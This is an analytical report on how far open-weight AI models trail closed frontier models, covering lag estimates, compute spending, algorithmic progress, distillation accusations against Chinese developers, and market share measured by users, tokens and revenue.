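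There is good evidence that new methods widen the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that are unlikely to appear in models' training data. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, and reasoning models then put the closed developers further ahead. CAISI's tests in November 2025 showed that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had caught up on mathematical reasoning just as agentic skills were starting to matter more. It scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5. On Cybench, where models work as agents on security problems, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

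The evidence is more mixed on whether each gap closes, and whether it closes faster than the last. On WeirdML, no open model had matched o1-preview after 11 months, not even the updated R1 that had caught up on SemiAnalysis's tests. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Raschka's figures for the lag at release also show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

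Other measures do show the lag shrinking. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the models it tested in 2026. According to yaroslavvb, the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, to 2.2 months in April 2026. But the older figures are uncertain, because early models score so low on today's tests that their ranking is partly luck. Using indexes from the same company, Raschka puts the best open model of July 2024 about two months behind, while yaroslavvb puts the best one of December 2024 almost ten months behind.

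An apparent trend in the gap can also last only a few weeks. In May 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarised CAISI's finding as a widening gap. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it about six months behind, two months less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of 6 to 12 months. But Kimi K3, also released in July, beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces in tests run by the evaluation company Arena. A week later, the British and American testers published the much less favourable results on hacking.

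The gap can also widen without a new training method. In September and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models, while Chinese developers released only small, fast ones. Some Chinese commentators wondered whether their country's developers had fallen behind for good, until Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the gap on the Intelligence Index to 3 points. The gap changed because the companies released their models at different times. As far as the public record shows, nobody invented or copied a new training method in those two months.

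### The forecast of zero lag by 3 December 2026

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through open-weight models' lags behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lags had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin then showed why this forecast is probably unreliable.

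Artificial Analysis also publishes results for 18 separate benchmarks, so Dborin repeated the calculation for each. The average lag hardly changed, at just under five months for the whole period. Most of the improvement on the main index came from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately.

The forecast failed. On 3 December open models were 93 days behind on the Progress Index, and a day later they were 11 or 12 points behind on the index Dborin had used. They had come closest in late October with the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Opus 5.5 had reached the same score shortly before.

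Projecting the shrinking lag forward in a straight line was always likely to mislead, because a developer that learns from closed models can match them sooner and sooner but can't match one that doesn't exist yet. To bring the lag to zero, an open-weight developer would have to reach a new level of capability before any closed developer did, which takes original research as well as fast imitation. Moonshot may be able to do some of that research, since it credits Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes in the model's design.

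Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and expects catching up to get harder as the frontier moves. Closed developers are now working on accounting, law and health care, where there are few good tests and much more of the useful data is private than in coding. If open models fall behind in those fields, the public indexes may be slow to show it.

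## How do open-weight developers keep up with less compute?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Both of these Chinese rivals publish model weights. Even so, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months.

When MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026, they had to publish their accounts. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports about Anthropic. MiniMax's figures cover nine months and Z.ai's six, so the table shows them scaled up to a full year.

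| Compute spending, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai | Anthropic compared with both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $4.1 billion | $190 million | $370 million | 7 times |
| Answering users' requests | $2.7 billion | $50 million | $20 million | 39 times |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $380 million | 11 times |

Much of the compute gap exists because Anthropic has more customers to serve, which does little to improve its next model. But MiniMax and Z.ai each have to develop their own models, and Anthropic spent 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax.

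Developers also spend much of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. The difference is smaller for language models, because MiniMax's share would have been about 12% without its video generator.

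Estimates for individual models give a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though this figure is speculative, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, took a sixteenth as many. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to Kimi's 145, but xAI probably used its compute inefficiently, so this comparison may exaggerate how efficient followers are.

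### What a few months' delay saves

Better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the amount falls by a factor of g each year, a developer that reaches the same capability L months after the leader needs this share of the leader's compute:

share = g^(−L/12)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer four months behind the leader needs 3^(−4/12), or about 69%, of the compute the leader used. It would have to be about 25 months behind to need only a tenth.

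The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Later estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The range is so wide because nobody can observe g directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability and assumed that:

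capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models in each family the same way at different sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

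Followers may improve their efficiency faster than the frontier as a whole. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that the compute other developers need to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method. It projected a factor of about 20 for the following year. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any later model that matched them would look like a huge advance in efficiency.

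| g | Estimate | Compute needed 4 months behind | Compute needed 6 months behind | Delay needed for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI, low end | 79% | 71% | 40 months |
| 3 | 2024 study | 69% | 58% | 25 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 55% | 41% | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 46% | 32% | 12 months |
| 20 | MIRI | 37% | 22% | 9 months |
| 50 | Epoch AI, high end | 27% | 14% | 7 months |

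None of these rates is high enough to produce a tenfold saving in six months, which would require a g of 100. A tenfold saving in four months would require a g of 1,000.

But the formula compares the follower's model with an older one, while the tenfold gap is between what the two developers can spend today. The most compute-intensive models use about five times as much training compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the model that a follower is trying to match took much less compute than the leader's next one. If c is the yearly growth in the leader's compute, then:

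share of the leader's current compute = (g × c)^(−L/12)

With c at 5, a developer that has a tenth of the leader's current compute should be about ten months behind if g is 3, and seven months behind if g is 10. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, so the formula explains much of how developers with less compute keep up. It doesn't explain why the lag has often been only three to six months since then, or how followers learn the leaders' methods, which it assumes they have straight away.

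Open-weight developers may benefit less than the leaders from methods that save compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for larger models, a developer with a tenth of the compute would gain less from the same idea. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far below the scale of any model discussed here.

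### Learning what works

Open-weight developers can learn many methods by reading about them. Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert relates it to Gated Delta Networks, an idea from late 2024 that owed much to academic research. Alibaba's Qwen models and Ai2's Olmo Hybrid adopted similar designs. The idea went from a research paper to a model near the frontier in less than two years.

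Researchers also take their knowledge to new employers, as some did in moving from OpenAI to Mistral. But the leaders read the same papers and can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Publishing and hiring can keep followers' methods up to date, but they also help the leaders, so they can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

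Open-weight developers also benefit from knowing that an approach works before spending compute on it. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months after o1-preview, took about a tenth of o1's training compute. The o1 figure is little more than a guess, but if it is right, DeepSeek saved far more compute than ordinary algorithmic progress could explain.

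Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 but scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

If followers could skip most of the experiments, they would spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly larger, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. A follower also needs time to use what it learns. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, its next training run might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

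### How Moonshot built Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, a year after K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so training it takes much less compute than training a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token. Moonshot also changed how information passes between the model's layers and improved its training methods and data. Moonshot estimates that together these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

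An improvement of 2.5 times in a year is slightly below even the older estimate of g, so Moonshot's own figure is not evidence that the company improves its methods faster than the rest of the industry. Much of K3's progress probably came from a larger training run and from post-training, which the figure may not fully cover.

K3's size may also have helped. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. A remark by the chief executive of Cursor, a maker of coding software, suggests that Opus has about 1.5 trillion parameters, which would make K3 nearly twice as large.

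Chinese developers may also have more compute than their published spending suggests. Z.ai's accounts, for example, may leave out the cost of equipment the company owns. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand think that Chinese developers gained access to many more advanced chips in the year before K3, by smuggling them or using them in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese-made chips are also improving, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a recent model entirely on them.

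Open-weight developers have few users to serve, so they can put most of their chips into research and training. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, as Moonshot found when demand for K3 used up its capacity within days.

Lambert also suspects that Chinese developers get more from each dollar, though he can't say exactly why. One possible reason is lower pay. An engineer on the Kimi team suggested to him another reason, that catching up costs less than working out what to do next.

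### Buying the same training tasks

During post-training, models practise tasks in environments that are expensive to build. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on these environments and other data. If several developers can buy from the same suppliers, a follower might be able to buy what the leaders used at a lower price a few months later.

A market for data and environments seems to be starting in China. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, the companies seemed to buy surprisingly little data from outside, though Brand warned that the developers might not have told them everything. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese firms that sold both. But a market that was only emerging in mid-2026 can't explain how DeepSeek caught up in early 2025.

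### What distillation can do

Companies often make smaller versions of their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Meta did this with Muse Glimmer. Distillation can take little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass on R1's reasoning skills to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, while the Swiss model Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

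| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models distilled from R1 kept most of its skill at mathematics but lost much more of its ability in science. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

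If g is 10 and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, even a threefold saving from distillation would cut the lag of a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute from seven months to less than four. The shorter lag is close to that of recent open-weight models. But a threefold saving from any other source would have the same effect, so this match doesn't prove that distillation is responsible.

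Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. A stronger model's worked examples are useful early in post-training, when a model learns its style and basic behavior. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that reinforcement learning instead makes distillation more valuable, because a strong model can grade those attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using a model like Fable 5 to grade them would be slow and extremely expensive.

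Researchers have also struggled to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher. Lambert says that one of the best public sets of reasoning examples still comes from a fairly old Qwen model, and that many attempts to improve on it with newer models have failed. He and Brand point out that if copying were enough, any developer could match K3 by training on its outputs.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

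In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens in breach of American developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

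Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The American agencies agree that the method is legitimate, but object to how the companies got access and the scale of their use. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

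DeepSeek responded to a narrower accusation in September 2025, when its researchers wrote in Nature that their web data contained text written by OpenAI's models, but that they had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. This doesn't show what they did in post-training. When Moonshot launched K3, it credited the model's efficiency to its design, training methods and data.

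Lambert wrote a few days after K3's launch, before the advisory came out, that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He has built open models himself and opposes restrictions on them, but the dates partly support his view. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but the US government ordered its suspension, so the public had had only about 18 days of access when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's outputs could hardly have shaped K3's pretraining. They could have helped in the last weeks of post-training, and the agencies say Moonshot also distilled older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

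The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. This suggests that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but those didn't come out until August and September of that year.

Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but GLM-5 could also have learned this from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web.

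An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better. Lambert thinks samples from a stronger model can gain a developer a few months in a particular field. That gain may be a small part of what goes into a model, but it is large relative to a total lag of three to six months.

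### What could widen the gap

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. If the methods continue to spread, a larger compute gap would add relatively little delay. With g at 10 and frontier compute growing fivefold a year, each doubling of the gap adds about two months to the expected lag, so an increase from tenfold to fortyfold would raise the lag from seven months to about eleven.

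The gap could well grow that much. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers have far less revenue to pay for such an increase, even if they could buy the chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quoted Z.ai's Tang Jie as saying it might be widening. Over a longer period, Chinese chipmakers could catch up. Distillation also weakens the controls, since it gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of compute that American companies paid for.

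American developers could also prevent competitors from distilling their best models by not releasing them publicly. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for a limited group of users. scaling01 estimated that it would score 161 on the ECI, compared with about 156 for K3, and projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Anthropic may have used Mythos to train Fable 5, the smaller model it sold to the public. scaling01 suspected that K3 looked close to the frontier partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

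Developers can make the models they sell harder to copy. Many show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full text is excellent training material. The three agencies also advise developers to look for suspicious use, give suspected copiers less useful answers, and share what they find with one another. These defences would reduce the head start that followers get in post-training from copying, but followers could still improve their models through reinforcement learning.

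AI that speeds up its own developers' research could do more to widen the gap. The expected lag of seven months assumes that followers soon learn the leaders' methods, but a company could use an unreleased model to find improvements and never publish them. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's effect on AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

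Open-weight developers can use AI in their research too. The American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software. According to scaling01, Moonshot's K3 is about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make experiments run faster on AI chips. Moonshot can use K3 for this as much as it likes, but it has far fewer chips to run the experiments on.

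## Who gets the users and the revenue, and in which countries?

An open-weight model that trails by a few months can still lose most of the paying customers, because buyers pay for a model's mistakes as well as its tokens. For any task:

expected cost = price of the attempt + (chance of failure × cost of a failure)

Suppose a closed model charges $1 per attempt and fails 10% of the time, while an open one charges 50 cents and fails 15% of the time. If each failure takes $25 of an engineer's time to fix, the closed model costs $3.50 per task on average and the open one $4.25. If a failure costs only $2, because someone has to rewrite a short summary, the closed model costs $1.20 and the open one 80 cents. The two models cost the same when a failure costs $10, so a lead of five percentage points in reliability could win the closed model nearly all the work where failures cost more than that,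 but almost none of the rest.

### Four ways to count market share

The market research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that less than 20% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from subscriptions. User counts give the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and a programmer who runs agents all day.

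Counting what people send to the models gives more weight to heavy users, but the results depend heavily on the unit. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In November 2026, agents made 21% of the requests on it, sent 79% of the tokens and accounted for 54% of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent usually sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so its average request in October had about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. Much of the growth in tokens therefore comes from agents resending the same material.

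| Measure | Who leads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | ChatGPT, in the US forecast for 2026 | How much each person uses or pays |
| **Requests** | DeepSeek, on OpenRouter in August 2026 | How long or difficult each request is |
| **Tokens** | Open-weight models, with 78% on OpenRouter in late November 2026 | What each token costs, if anything |
| **Revenue** | Closed models, with nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter | Free use, and models that people run on their own machines |

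Developers' revenue is also a weak measure of how much open models are used, because a customer may pay a company that hosts the model instead of its developer. In 2025, sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own computers doesn't appear in any of these figures.

### What OpenRouter's data show

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That was a rapid change from the first week of December 2025, when open-weight models processed 31% of the tokens. DeepSeek also took first place by weekly requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

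OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however, because they have chosen a service whose main attraction is that it makes switching models easy. The data also exclude use through developers' own paid interfaces, cloud platforms, private installations, and consumer apps and websites, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They therefore don't count someone using the ChatGPT app or a bank buying Claude through Amazon.

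A few popular models can also account for much of the total. In the week that ended on 22 November, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%. Some tokens are also free. In early September, two of the top ten entries in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) were free versions of models from Nvidia and MiniMax.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway to many models. The table compares the two services as a check.

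| Period | Gateway | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 73–78% | Just over 25% |

Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models passed half of Vercel's tokens in August, reaching 56%. But Vercel's spending figures use list prices, which ignore discounts. Its open-weight shares for July cover only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the true shares were probably a little higher once open models from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba are included.

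On both gateways, open-weight models' share of spending is rising but remains far below their share of tokens. OpenRouter's November figures imply that closed models brought in eight to ten times as much money per token as open ones. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a risk that cheap Chinese models would turn America's best models into "expensive niche products". So far, those models still bring in most of the money. Also in July, Anthropic processed 30% of Vercel's tokens and collected 65% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

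### Did buyers overpay in 2025?

The 2025 figures in the table come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which matched benchmark scores with daily prices and token counts for every model on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Weighted by use, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open models. Open models averaged 90% of closed models' scores on GPQA, the public science test. Even so, in one week of September Anthropic earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter and DeepSeek's models earned $76,000.

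Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that scored lower and cost more than an open model, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The average price would have fallen by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

The estimate for the whole market is shaky because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of it. Nagle and Yue argue that their sample makes the figure conservative, since OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try open models. But they accept that buyers may care about things their data don't include. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the saving leaves out the cost of switching.

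The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so a closed model that looked like worse value on GPQA, a public test, may still have been better at a customer's actual work. If it failed less often on expensive tasks, paying six times as much per token could have been sensible.

Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's 2025 data that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand. Between mid-2025 and November 2026, however, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about a fifth to about three-quarters as many customers switched to them. Some of these customers do seem to have been missing a bargain, but the shift doesn't prove that the 2025 models were good enough to justify switching earlier. OpenRouter credits it to open models becoming good enough to run agents, which use so many tokens that small price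 differences add up quickly.

### Developers try open models more often than they launch them

In May 2026, Mozilla and the data company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

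| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who run them in a live product | 51% | 63% |
| All developers with one in a live product | 40% | 45% |
| Live use at small businesses | 53–57% at every size | 54% |
| Live use at large enterprises | 53–57% at every size | 73% |

Open models are more popular with developers, but slightly more developers have deployed a closed one to customers, as the third row (the product of the first two) shows. The survey doesn't measure how much each developer uses a model, so someone who tries a small open model once a month counts the same as someone who spends $50,000 a month on Claude.

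According to SlashData, the difficulty of running open models holds developers back more than the models' quality. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named infrastructure costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. SlashData also argues that spending more isn't enough to overcome these obstacles, because large enterprises launch open models hardly more often than small businesses do.

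But the most common complaint is infrastructure costs, which doesn't quite fit that argument. Large enterprises might also prefer closed models for reasons unrelated to tooling, such as an existing contract with a cloud company. Mozilla has an interest in the answer because it supports open models and wants people to build better tools for them. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report that includes the survey as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

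### What one workload costs

Tokens from closed models cost far more on average than tokens from open ones, partly because customers buy different kinds of model. Much of the traffic to open models goes to small, fast ones such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, while much of the spending on closed models goes to large ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. The price difference is smaller between models of similar ability. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5, and scored within three points of both.

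Requests from agents on OpenRouter average 86,200 tokens. If 99% of those tokens are input, a software company whose agents make 100,000 such requests a month sends about 8.5 billion input tokens and receives 86 million output tokens. The table shows the company's monthly bill with Opus 5.5 and with each of two open-weight models. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro for output, and the calculation assumes the same ratio for input.

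| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Monthly bill | Monthly bill with stored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** (closed) | $4 | $20 | $35,900 | $12,000 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** (open-weight) | $2 | $10 | $17,900 | $6,000 |
| **Ergo** (open-weight) | $1 | $3 | $8,800 | $2,800 |

The last column assumes that the provider has stored 80% of the input from earlier requests and charges an eighth of the usual price for it, roughly the average discount on OpenRouter. Opus with stored input costs less than Kimi without it. Between January and November 2026, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per million tokens fell from 88 cents to 14 cents. Reusing stored input accounted for 33% of the fall and moving to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

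The failure formula shows when Opus is worth the extra money. Agents on OpenRouter take about 112 turns per conversation, so if each turn is one request and each conversation is one task, the company attempts roughly 890 tasks a month. With stored input, Opus costs about $6.70 more per task than Kimi. In Amazon's private test of software engineering, Opus succeeded on 85.3% of tasks and Kimi on 58.6%. At those rates, Opus is the better buy if a failure costs more than $25, which is 15 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Going by DeepSWE, the public test in which Kimi scored higher, the company would have no reason to pay more for Opus.

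This calculation assumes all three models use the same number of tokens, although Ergo tends to need more. Prices also change quickly, and open models don't always get cheaper. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price.

### Why buyers still pay more

Buyers seem to choose the level of ability a task needs, then look for a good price at that level. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent on coding. On OpenRouter in November, the largest category of spending was writing and changing software. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*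 (陈, 2026).

Kimi's second place suggests that customers will pay for an open model when it can do difficult work. Vercel found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open-weight models to win a lot of business at high prices, more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. The two models accounted for all of the increase in the open-weight share of spending that month. Their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, took that share mostly from Google, while Anthropic kept about two-thirds of spending.

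Some weaknesses matter more in daily use than an overall score suggests. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts in a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. A law firm searching thousands of pages of evidence couldn't accept DeepSeek's lower accuracy, however cheap the model was.

Large companies also pay for support and help with compliance. Closed providers usually include an outside security audit, terms that meet American health-privacy rules, and a promise not to keep customers' data. A company that runs an open model itself has to arrange much of this. Closed models can also be simple to buy, because they are sold through partners such as Amazon and Google, which already supply many businesses with computing. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through such partners. But American companies can buy open models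 from the same cloud providers, so this advantage may not last.

Nagle told Eastwood that companies build whole systems around a closed model and that moving to an open one costs money in the short run. Some also believe, wrongly, that using an open model makes their data public. Vercel's data suggest switching is easy for at least some customers. On its gateway, changing models takes one line of code, and three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. When Claude Fable 5 came back after the government suspension, its daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new.

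Large companies may behave differently from the teams on a gateway. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in live products and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. But Anthropic was gaining quickly, and its total revenue has since passed OpenAI's, so even large companies can't be completely tied to a supplier.

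### Where the customers are

The leading American firms have users in most of the world but earn much of their money at home. In September 2025 Anthropic said nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). Only about a third of its revenue that year came from abroad. Both figures can be true because consumers provide little of Anthropic's revenue, and American businesses evidently provide a lot of it.

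The computers used for AI are also concentrated in a few countries. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power recorded in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's capacity, and companies have since announced large sites elsewhere, including OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi and Norway. Still, a Brazilian company that uses a leading closed model probably depends on an American firm and American chips, and often on a data centre in the United States.

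This gives foreign governments a reason to be wary. According to Mozilla, 47 countries now restrict the processing of critical work abroad. To handle that work, the developer of a closed model has to build or rent computers in the country or persuade the government to make an exception. An open-weight model avoids this because a local company can host it.

The American firms also don't serve some large markets, including China, which has more than a billion internet users. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries. OpenAI began blocking developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to mostly Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

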